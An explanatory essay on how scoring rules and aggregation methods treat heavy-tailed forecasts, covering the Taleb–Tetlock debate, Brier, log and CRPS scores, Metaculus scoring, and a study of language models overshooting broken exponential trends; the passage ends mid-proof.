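When forecasters supply whole distributions, the method of combining them determines the group's tail. Suppose nine forecasters expect an exponential quantity with a mean of 3, and a tenth expects a Pareto law with the same mean and α = 1.5. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) describes several ways to combine them:

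- Averaging the ten probabilities gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 100. The group forecast inherits the tenth forecaster's tail index, and if that forecaster's mean were infinite, the group's would be too.
- Averaging the quantiles gives a milder result. The group's 1-in-10,000 level is then 71 instead of 100.
- Taking the median gives a chance of 1 in 300 trillion, as if the tenth forecaster had not taken part. Trimming the most extreme forecasts before averaging has much the same effect.

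Averaging the probabilities is the safest choice when planning for extremes, because each forecaster's tail keeps its share of the combined forecast. Anyone who reports a median should also report the spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts, gives a median probability of 60% that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Across the survey's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variance, which a single median omits.

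### Do yes/no forecasts say anything about the tail?

Taleb and Philip Tetlock disagree about whether skill at estimating probabilities helps at all with heavy tails. Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Tetlock is a psychologist whose team won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Taleb declined to take part in those tournaments, and the two men still disagreed after writing a paper together in 2013. The dispute sharpened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Taleb (2020) published a short statement against single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed variables. Both the statement and the fuller paper that followed, with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, also criticized forecasting tournaments.

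*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found a very heavy tail in pandemic deaths over 2,500 years, with an estimated tail index below 1. Taleb and colleagues later drew nine random samples of 30 from the 72 pandemics in the data, and the index was below 1 each time. They concluded that the shape of a tail can be stable and knowable even when its average is not, so scientists should study the shape, and they called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tails a "masquerade".

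Taleb's strongest argument is mathematical. Let K be a threshold and P(X > K) the probability of passing it. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split the expected loss from outcomes above K into two parts:

K × P(X > K) + the area under the tail probability beyond K.

The expected loss from events above a threshold has two parts: the probability of crossing the threshold times the threshold itself, and that probability times the average excess over the threshold. A yes/no forecast supplies only the first part. For a bell curve and an event with a 1% chance, the second part adds only about 15%. For a Pareto law with tail exponent α, the second part is 1/(α − 1) times the first, so at α = 1.1 it is ten times as large. In that case, a forecaster who multiplied exactly the right probability by the threshold would capture only one-eleventh of the expected loss.

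The probability of exceeding a threshold can fall while the expected loss from exceeding it rises. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives an example in which a log-normal quantity becomes more uncertain while its mean stays the same. If the standard deviation of its logarithm rises from 1 to 4, the chance of exceeding the mean falls from 31% to 2%, while the share of the mean that comes from those outcomes rises from 69% to 98%.

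Taleb also tells of a trader who thinks the market will probably rise and bets that it will fall, which makes sense if a fall, though less likely, would be much larger. By contrast, the investment bank Morgan Stanley made a mistake in 2007 when it tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices with positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily in a severe one.

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure tails. The organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Small events of this kind, such as a naval skirmish, can give early warning of large ones.

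Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that precaution requires judgments of probability. Taleb and colleagues want society to act early against systemic risks without waiting for evidence, but they also accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. Separating the frivolous claims from the serious ones means judging how likely each is, even if nobody writes down a number. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a story must be before an expert on extremes would dismiss it.

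The 2023 rejoinder does not answer that question. Taleb and colleagues apply precaution to multiplicative processes with heavy tails that threaten a whole system. This criterion excludes many stories without assigning them probabilities. But Tetlock and colleagues are right that someone still has to decide whether a new threat meets the criterion, and that for a technology with no record of disasters, the decision can only be a judgment of likelihood.

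The rejoinder instead shows that if a forecaster's error about a probability follows a common bell-like or flat distribution between 0 and 1, the corresponding threshold can have an infinite mean. This result depends on allowing the probability to be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is known to be within a factor of two, the threshold is off by at most a factor of 1.6 at α = 1.5. Probability forecasts can therefore still be useful, but their errors must be small relative to the true probability, because an error of 0.001 is large when the true probability is 0.0001.

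Nobody knows whether anyone has that kind of accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested this. In a separate paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call existing tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of forecasting existential risk and propose training people to judge probabilities below 1%.

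In forecasts of existential risk, the wording of a question can matter more than the forecaster's skill. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey in which the public's answers differed by six orders of magnitude depending on whether it asked for probabilities or odds. They expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, but did not know by how much.

### Three probabilities and a threshold

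Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, and forecasters estimate the chance that a loss exceeds 1,000. That chance equals 1,000^(−α), so any estimate determines α and therefore the tail expectation. The last column gives the tail expectation with losses capped at one million.

| Chance of exceeding 1,000 | Implied α | Tail expectation | Tail expectation, capped at 1 million |
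|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.33 | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.0005 | 1.10 | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | infinite | 7,900 |

Under these assumptions, a yes/no probability determines both how often an extreme loss happens and its average size. It is therefore very informative about the tail, contrary to what Taleb and colleagues suggest.

But all three probabilities would look like "very unlikely" in a report, and the record is hardly enough to distinguish them. A thousand losses in a row without one above 1,000 would happen 90% of the time if the chance were 0.0001 and 37% of the time if it were 0.001. Yet doubling the probability from 0.0005 to 0.001 raises the tail expectation from 11,000 to infinity. Tournament questions in the 10% to 90% range give forecasters no practice at distinguishing such small probabilities.

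The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that the power law starts at 1. If forecasters know only that losses above 1,000 follow a power law, and agree that the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.001, the tail expectation could be almost anything. A second yes/no forecast, on whether losses will exceed 10,000, determines it, because the ratio of the two chances gives α. If the chance of exceeding 10,000 is 0.00001, then α is 2 and the tail expectation is 2,000. If it is 0.00005, α is about 1.3 and the tail expectation is about 4,300. If it is 0.0001, α is 1 and the tail expectation is infinite.

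The area in the second part of Taleb's formula is a sum of yes/no probabilities at every threshold beyond K, so forecasts at enough thresholds would recover the whole expected loss. But the thresholds continue without limit, and forecasters may know least about the ones that matter most.

### What to forecast instead

A cap on event size makes the expected loss finite. In the table, the capped tail expectation (the average size of events above 1,000) only about doubles, from 3,700 to 7,900, as the chance of exceeding 1,000 rises tenfold. The expected loss from these events is the chance multiplied by the average size, so it rises about 21-fold. Most of that increase comes from the probability, which Tetlock's methods try to improve. Under a cap, therefore, a better probability estimate does give a better estimate of expected loss, which is the link the rejoinder called for.

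The cap has to come from the decision the forecast is for. An insurer might use the most it would pay on one policy, and a government might use the size of its emergency fund. The choice affects the answer, so a forecaster must state it. With α = 1, raising the cap from a million to a billion lifts the tail expectation from 7,900 to 14,800. A cap also leaves out losses beyond it, which somebody will still bear. The forecast should therefore include the chance of exceeding the cap, which in the table ranges from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million.

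Quantiles are easier to estimate than averages, at least within the range of the data. At α = 1.1 the true 90th percentile is 8.1, and the estimate will fall between about 7 and 10 in 95% of records with 1,000 outcomes. A record of that size is too small to estimate a 1-in-10,000 level directly, so estimates of such extreme quantiles depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which the forecaster should also state.

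Probabilities at several thresholds give information that a median and an average leave out. Even Taleb and colleagues, who consider tail probabilities useless for managing risk, accept that people can forecast them. A single probability may well be useless for that purpose, but a series of them, at thresholds spaced by factors of ten and continuing past the worst case on record, shows how quickly the forecaster thinks the tail falls. Cotra's three quantiles for the time horizon at the end of 2026 were compatible with anywhere from a 1% to a 5% chance of exceeding 100 hours. Stating the probability of exceeding 100 hours would have shown what Cotra believed.

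## How scoring rules treat a large surprise

Two forecasters can publish the same median but disagree sharply about the tail. Which of them has the better record depends on both the outcomes and the scoring rule, because common scoring rules give very different weight to a single extreme outcome.

### Scores for yes/no events

A score is simplest to treat as a penalty, so lower is better. Under a proper rule, no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

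For a yes/no event, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero only when p equals q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper, with a penalty of −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

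The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty has no limit. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the penalties are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score therefore penalizes the two forecasts almost equally, even though the second gave the event a tenth of the probability.

The same is true on average over many events. If the true probability is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% loses about 0.00008 per question under the Brier score, less than the 0.0001 lost by a forecaster who says 10% when the truth is 11%. Under the log score, the penalty for the tenfold error is 26 times as large as the penalty for the error of one percentage point. Since the expected loss from a heavy tail depends on ratios between small probabilities, the log score is better for grading forecasts of those probabilities.

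### Scores for numbers

When the outcome is a number, the score has to evaluate the whole predictive distribution. The log score extends directly to this case, with a penalty of −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the outcome. The penalty depends only on the density at the outcome, so two forecasts with the same density there get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

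The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give it as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it was and 0 if it was not. It also equals the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

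The pinball loss, or quantile loss, grades a single quantile. If a forecaster gives q as the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), the loss is

τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below it.

For a forecast of the 90th percentile, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels.

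As an outcome moves further out, these penalties grow at different speeds. A Brier score stops growing once the outcome passes its threshold. The pinball loss grows linearly, and the CRPS eventually does too, at one unit of penalty per unit of distance. How fast the log penalty grows depends on the tail that the forecaster reported. It grows with the square of the distance for a normal tail, linearly for an exponential tail, and only with the logarithm of the outcome for a power-law tail. A forecaster who reports a heavier tail receives a smaller log penalty for an extreme outcome, but a larger one for outcomes near the middle, where the forecast has less density.

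### Two forecasters with the same median

Suppose two forecasts of a time horizon are both log-normal with a median of 24 hours. The narrow forecast has a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, close to what Cotra's January quantiles implied. Its 80th percentile is 40 hours, and it gives a 1 in 4,900 chance of more than 200 hours. The wide forecast has a standard deviation of 1.2 on the same scale, an 80th percentile of 66 hours, and a 1 in 26 chance of more than 200 hours.

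If the outcome is 24 hours, the narrow forecast has twice the density there, so its log score is higher by ln 2, or 0.69. If the outcome is 200 hours, the wide forecast's log score is higher by 4.0. The table shows the same comparison for other scores. Its last column assumes that every outcome is either 24 or 200 hours, and gives the share of 200-hour outcomes above which the wide forecast has the better average score.

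| Score | Narrow leads at 24 hours by | Wide leads at 200 hours by | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.69 | 3.99 | 15% |
| CRPS of the logarithm | 0.14 | 0.30 | 32% |
| CRPS in hours | 4.7 | 28 | 14% |
| Pinball loss, 90th percentile, in hours | 6.0 | 54 | 10% |
| Brier score, threshold 100 hours | 0.014 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Brier score, threshold 24 hours | 0 | 0 | none |

A Brier score at a threshold of 24 hours can't distinguish the two forecasts. Both have a median of 24 hours, so both give a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold and score 0.25 whatever happens. At 100 hours their scores differ, because the narrow forecast gives a 0.9% chance of exceeding the threshold and the wide one gives 11.7%. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the scores reflect the disagreement.

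The log score and the CRPS diverge further as the outcome becomes more extreme. If the outcome is 2,000 hours instead of 200, the wide forecast's lead in log score rises from 4 to about 20, but its lead in CRPS of the logarithm rises only from 0.30 to 0.34. That second lead cannot rise further, because beyond a certain point both forecasts miss by about the same distance. Even if every surprise were extremely large, surprises would have to make up 29% of outcomes for the wide forecast to have the better average CRPS of the logarithm.

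*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS stays finite even when a forecast gives zero probability to what happened. This keeps one blunder from ruining a good forecaster's score, but it can seem lenient. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. For somebody choosing an adviser on rare disasters, the most important mistake to penalize is confidently calling an event impossible when it then happens.

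The break-even shares also exaggerate the contrast between the two scores, because real outcomes come in more than two sizes. If outcomes follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 24 hours, the wide forecast has the better expected log score once the standard deviation of their logarithm exceeds 0.82, and the better expected CRPS of the logarithm once it exceeds 0.87. Over a long enough record, the two scores would nearly always agree on the better forecaster. Over a short record they may disagree, and neither is reliable. Even if the wide forecast is exactly right, the narrow one gets the better log score on half of all questions.

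### Raw numbers or logarithms

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same whether they forecast in hours or in logarithms of hours, because changing the scale adds the same amount to both penalties. Differences in CRPS depend on the scale, and when tails are heavy, the choice of scale can decide which forecaster ranks higher.

Jordan and colleagues state that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If a forecaster's honest belief has an infinite mean, every possible forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, and the rule gives them no reason to prefer the honest one. The formula may still return an ordinary-looking score for a particular outcome, so the organiser may not notice the problem. It would arise with the gamma-shaped belief about growth rates, which gave an infinite mean time horizon eight years ahead. The logarithm of the time horizon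 has a finite mean, so scoring the logarithm solves the problem.

The other difficulty is that questions about larger quantities count for more on the raw scale. Suppose the same two forecasters, with the same spreads, also forecast a quantity whose median is 2,400 hours. On the raw scale, every penalty is a hundred times larger than on the original questions. If the outcome is 20,000 hours, the wide forecast gains about 2,800 points on the narrow one, enough to cancel the narrow forecast's lead from 600 of the original questions. On the logarithmic scale, the large question counts as much as any other.

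Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, studied this problem in forecasts of COVID-19. They recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS, and using that score alongside the usual one. The log-scale score measures relative error and how well the forecaster judged the rate of exponential growth.

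Suppose a time horizon of 24 hours doubles three times in a year, to 192 hours. One forecaster expected two doublings and predicted 96 hours, and another expected four and predicted 384. Each was wrong by one doubling, but the higher forecast is off by 192 hours and the lower by 96. If both make the same yearly mistake for three years, the higher forecast's error in hours is eight times the lower's. Scoring in hours therefore favours people who underestimate exponential growth over people who overestimate it by the same number of doublings. Using natural logarithms, both errors are 0.69 after one year.

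Bosse and colleagues compared scoring in raw counts with scoring in logarithms, using seven models that had forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. In raw counts, models scored worst when they missed a peak and kept predicting growth while cases were already falling. In logarithms, they were penalised more for missing the start of an upswing while numbers were still low. The ranking of models changed, although the combined forecast that the organisers recommended still ranked first. The researchers first had to remove a few erroneous forecasts, fewer than 0.2% of any model's, because these influenced the averages too much.

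For AI capability, logarithms are usually the better choice, since an early sign of faster growth matters more than the exact height of a curve. For incident severity, they can mislead. On a logarithmic scale, forecasting 10 deaths when there are 20 is as bad as forecasting 10 million when there are 20 million, and a planner who has to pay for the harm can't treat those errors as equal. Incidents with no harm are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every count, and they show that the size of this constant changes how much small places count in the result.

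Taking the logarithm of the CRPS values, instead of computing the CRPS on log-transformed forecasts and outcomes, produces an improper score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, this score favoured overconfident models.

*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) describes a family of scores that compromise between the two scales. They work like the CRPS but raise each distance to a power β between 0 and 2. At β = 1 the score is the CRPS, and a smaller β makes a large miss count for less and lets the score handle forecasts with heavier tails. The paper's example compares five models, including one that is off by 0.1 everywhere and one that is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. The model with the rare large miss ranks first at β = 0.2 and fourth at β = 2. Other scores count only the region above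 a chosen threshold, as *Beyond the record* (2026) does for record-breaking weather.

### When more capable models scored worse

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) shows how far the choice of score can change a conclusion about language models. It compared 29 models whose scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index ran from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). Much of the data came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building empires. The researchers paused games between AI players at some turn and gave the models a written report on the state of the world. The models then answered yes/no questions, such as whether a treasury would be larger by a later turn, and gave five quantiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles) for the corresponding quantities.

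The rank correlation between capability and accuracy is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse. On the yes/no questions, graded by Brier score, the correlation was +0.45. On the numerical questions, graded by CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest range and −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The difference in questions might explain that reversal, so Merrill and colleagues also computed Brier scores from the same quantiles, with the median outcome as the threshold. On the four quantities that could fall as well as rise, such as territory and population, the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS for the same forecasts.

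The researchers repeated the test on other data, mostly giving the models unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Series | Correlation of capability with CRPS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention ends | 50 | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a crash | 50 | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months from December 2005 | 19 | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 | −0.59 |
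| US measles before the vaccine, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza seasons | 50 | +0.14 |

The reversal appeared where growth was faster than linear until the trend broke. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their trends were known to have broken, so these series show that the failure can happen but not how often. The measles data are stronger evidence because they include every state and season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate records.

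The pinball losses showed that the problem was in the upper tail. In the game, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest range to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models identified the exponential trend and extended it, so their upper quantiles were far above the outcome when the trend broke. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but followed the trend anyway, and its median was about seven million times too high.

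Across all models, the 90th percentile lay above only 61% of outcomes in the game and 21% for measles 16 weeks ahead. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so their upper tails were not simply worse. They covered extreme outcomes more often, but in doing so they overshot ordinary ones by very large amounts.

For the measles data, Merrill and colleagues computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so the reversal must come mainly from thresholds above nearly all the outcomes. If a forecast's upper quantiles are absurdly high, this region is very wide on a raw scale, and the models lose a little at each threshold in it. The researchers recommend either a score such as the CRPS or Brier scores at thresholds in the upper tail. Their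 results suggest that those thresholds would have to go well beyond the 90th percentile of past outcomes.

A few forecasts can also dominate an average. In a separate experiment, the researchers had four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 continue 100 simulated epidemics. For the largest version with post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant), the median CRPS at the longest range was 23,000. The mean was about 4 × 10⁵⁴, although no simulated population exceeded a million people. The researchers therefore left out the most extreme 10% of scores at each end, but the mean was still 4 × 10¹⁶. Trimming scores makes a table readable, but it removes the worst forecasts.

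Telling models what they were forecasting sometimes helped. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the country and period did nothing for hyperinflation, even though models asked directly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tries. Forecasts of AI time horizons, like these data, involve exponential growth and a possible break. So far growth has sped up, so a raw-scale CRPS would have rewarded forecasters who extrapolated aggressively, but it would penalize them severely if growth stalled.

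### How forecasting platforms score numbers

All of Metaculus' scores derive from the log score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. For a numerical question, forecasters draw a probability density over a range set by the organisers. Metaculus rescales the range so that a flat forecast has a density of about 1, then adds 0.01 to every density and caps densities at about 35. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one and runs from −230 to +183 for numerical questions.

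The 0.01 that Metaculus adds to each density limits both the loss from a surprise and the reward for foreseeing one. Suppose the two forecasters with a median of 24 hours face a question that ranges from 0 to 400 hours. At 200 hours, the narrow forecast's density is 0.003 and the wide one's is 0.14. Adding 0.01 raises these to 0.013 and 0.15, which shrinks the wide forecast's lead from 4.0 to 2.5 and raises the share of 200-hour outcomes it needs to break even from 15% to 22%. Where a forecaster thinks the true density is well below 0.01, forecasting the tail carefully barely improves their expected score.

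If a range has an open upper bound, the outcome may land above it. Metaculus collects only the total probability above the bound, not a density, and if the outcome lands there, it scores the forecast like a yes/no question. With an open bound at 100 hours, the wide forecast would beat the narrow one by 2.6 whether the outcome was 101 hours or 10,000. Forecasters then have an incentive to get the probability of passing the bound right, but none to think about how far past it the outcome might go. Organisers could recover some of the missing information by setting the bound well beyond any plausible outcome or by adding yes/no questions at higher thresholds.

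Metaculus also limits forecasts on yes/no questions to probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to enter 1 in 1,000. In the earlier example of losses above 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance gave a tail expectation of 4,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance gave an infinite one. The worst Baseline score on a yes/no question is −897, about four times the worst on a numerical one, so missing the same surprise can lower a forecaster's score far more if the organisers ask about it as a yes/no question.

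The penalty also depends on timing. Metaculus averages each score over the planned life of the question and counts zero for any time after an early resolution. Someone who gives 1% to an event on a ten-year question would score −564 if it happened at the very end, but only about −56 if it happened after one year. Honest forecasting requires this rule, because otherwise people could gain by starting near 100% on questions that can resolve early only if the event happens. But the rule also means that an early breakthrough, the typical capability surprise, only slightly lowers the scores of those who missed it.

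The Peer score can fail to reflect a collective miss because it compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question and always sums to zero. If everyone gave the Riemann hypothesis the same tiny chance of being solved in 2026, everyone's Peer score would be zero even if someone solved it. The Baseline score, or the probabilities themselves, would show whether the community was surprised.

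Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that total, with nothing for a negative total. This makes gambling attractive, because prize money grows faster than the score and a large negative total earns the same as a small one. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions. Questions about AI are often not independent, since one unexpectedly strong model can cause a dozen of them to resolve the same way. Metaculus usually gives highly correlated questions less weight, but the organisers have to recognise the correlation first.

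Other platforms cut off the tail at different points. The COVID-19 Forecast Hubs, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams, used a version of the CRPS computed from quantiles. The European hub used 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, so a team's beliefs about the worst 1% of outcomes affected its score only through the position of the 99th percentile. ForecastBench, a benchmark for language models, uses only yes/no questions, and Merrill and colleagues point out that such a benchmark would not have detected the failure they found.

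## Scoring forecasts of extreme outcomes

Grading forecasters only on the questions where something extreme happened rewards those who always predict disaster, so it is a poor way to find out who forecasts extremes well.

### Grading only the extreme cases

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem in its title with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a signal and noise, with the signal supplying a third of the variance, and the outcomes overall followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and reported the true distribution given that signal. The "unconditional" forecaster did not know the signal and reported the overall bell curve every time. The "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast. Lower scores are better, and the last three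 columns cover only outcomes above 1.64, the highest 5%.

| Forecaster | Absolute error | CRPS | Log score | Absolute error, top 5% | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 2.04 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 2.05 | 5.90 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but beats the perfect forecaster on every measure when only the top 5% of outcomes are scored. Those outcomes, all above 1.64, average about 2.06. On average, only a third of that comes from the signal, and the rest is unpredictable noise. The perfect forecast is therefore about 1.4 too low in these cases, and the extremist's is about 1.1 too high.

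A stronger signal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The extremist has a lower squared error than an honest forecaster on the top 5% of cases only if the signal explains less than about 39% of the variance. As long as any noise remains, though, adding some amount smaller than the extremist's to every forecast will still beat honest forecasts on cases selected for high outcomes.

Lerch and colleagues found a similar reversal in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Across all 106 quarters, the best of four statistical models let its parameters and volatility drift over time. Its CRPS for current-quarter growth was 0.292, against 0.330 for a simpler model with constant parameters. On roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model was slightly ahead (0.654 against 0.659), and its lead was larger at the longer of the two forecast ranges (0.870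 against 0.970). The inflation results were even less plausible, since in high-inflation quarters all four models seemed to forecast inflation better at the longer range than for the current quarter.

Selecting cases by outcome amounts to multiplying a score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the true density is g, a forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of g. When the weight is 1 above some level r and 0 below it, that density is g with everything below r cut off, so the forecaster does best by declaring it certain that the outcome will exceed r.

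### Praise for calling a surprise

After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. The opposite mistake is to punish people for not predicting a disaster they had no good reason to expect. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

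Anyone who publicly predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 now looks far-sighted, but how much credit they deserve depends on what else they predicted. Suppose 20 possible AI breakthroughs each have a 5% chance of happening this year, and one happens. A careful forecaster gave each of them 5%, and an enthusiast gave each of them 90%. On the breakthrough that happened, the log penalty is 3.0 for the careful forecaster and 0.1 for the enthusiast, and a journalist looking for people who expected it will find only enthusiasts. Over all 20, the careful forecaster's total penalty is 4.0 and the enthusiast's is 43.9.

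In the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, the forecasters who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall, according to work by Denrell and Fang that Lerch and colleagues cite.

If the Riemann proof arrives, someone who gave it 20% when others gave it 1% earns a log score 3.0 higher on that question and should keep that lead. To check whether the forecast reflected skill, a scorer can collect every case where that person gave a surprise a high probability and count how many of those surprises happened. Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't bias this check, because a calibrated forecaster's 20% events should happen 20% of the time.

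### Weights fixed in advance

The accepted remedy is to score every case but give more weight to part of the range of possible outcomes, and to choose the weights before anyone knows what will happen. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls the threshold-weighted CRPS the most extensively used score of this kind:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(x) on each threshold x. If w is 1 above r and 0 below it, the score adds up Brier scores only for thresholds above r. When the outcome is below r, the forecaster is still penalized for any probability they put above r.

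The censored likelihood score does the same for the log score:

−w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − ∫ w(x) f(x) dx).

With the same choice of w, the penalty is −ln f(y) if the outcome y is above r. If the outcome is below r, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to staying below r, regardless of the exact outcome.

The narrow and wide forecasters both had a median time horizon of 24 hours. A third forecaster, the alarmist, has a median of 200 hours and the same spread as the narrow forecaster. The penalties below show how this works when r is 100 hours and the CRPS is computed on the logarithm of hours.

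| Forecaster | Censored likelihood, outcome below 100 | Censored likelihood, outcome 200 | twCRPS, outcome below 100 | twCRPS, outcome 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01 | 11.95 | 0.00001 | 0.690 |
| Wide | 0.12 | 7.96 | 0.004 | 0.597 |
| Alarmist | 2.09 | 5.71 | 0.426 | 0.138 |

Grading only the 200-hour cases would put the alarmist first. If one outcome in 20 is 200 hours and the rest are below 100, the average censored likelihood penalty across all cases is 0.52 for the wide forecaster, 0.61 for the narrow one and 2.27 for the alarmist. The threshold-weighted CRPS gives the same order, but the wide forecaster's lead over the narrow one is tiny (0.0340 against 0.0345).

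In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, both weighted scores ranked the perfect forecaster first again. With the weight on outcomes above 1.64, the censored likelihood penalties were 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. In the inflation data, the model with drifting parameters regained its lead. Both scores require full predictive distributions, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) develops a similar approach for single-number forecasts.

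### When nothing passes the threshold

If no outcome passes the threshold, weighted scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster put beyond it, and the forecaster who put the least there gets the best score. This problem gets worse as the threshold rises. Suppose the wide forecast is exactly right and gives a 1% chance of passing a threshold of 400 hours. In 50 independent questions, there is a 62% chance that no outcome passes it, and the narrow forecaster then scores better despite underestimating the tail.

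Lerch and colleagues tested weighted scores on samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, the scores identified the better forecast less often. The threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood also increasingly favored the forecast with the thinner tail.

Weighting also discards evidence. If the wide forecast is right, its expected lead over the narrow one is 0.81 per question under the ordinary log score. Under the censored likelihood score, the lead is 0.34 with a threshold of 100 hours and 0.09 with a threshold of 400. When one of the forecasts is correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test can beat one that uses the ratio of their full likelihoods, which is what the ordinary log score measures. Weighted scores are worth using when no forecast is right everywhere and errors in the tail matter most, but they don't make a short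 record more informative.

### Why no score can check the tail itself

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a limit that more data would not remove. Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty of forecast F when outcomes follow G. Take any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, and any true distribution G for which a heavier-tailed alternative exists. Then for every ε above zero, however small, there is a forecast F* whose tail is heavier than G's and for which

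|S(F*, G) − S(G, G)| ≤ ε.

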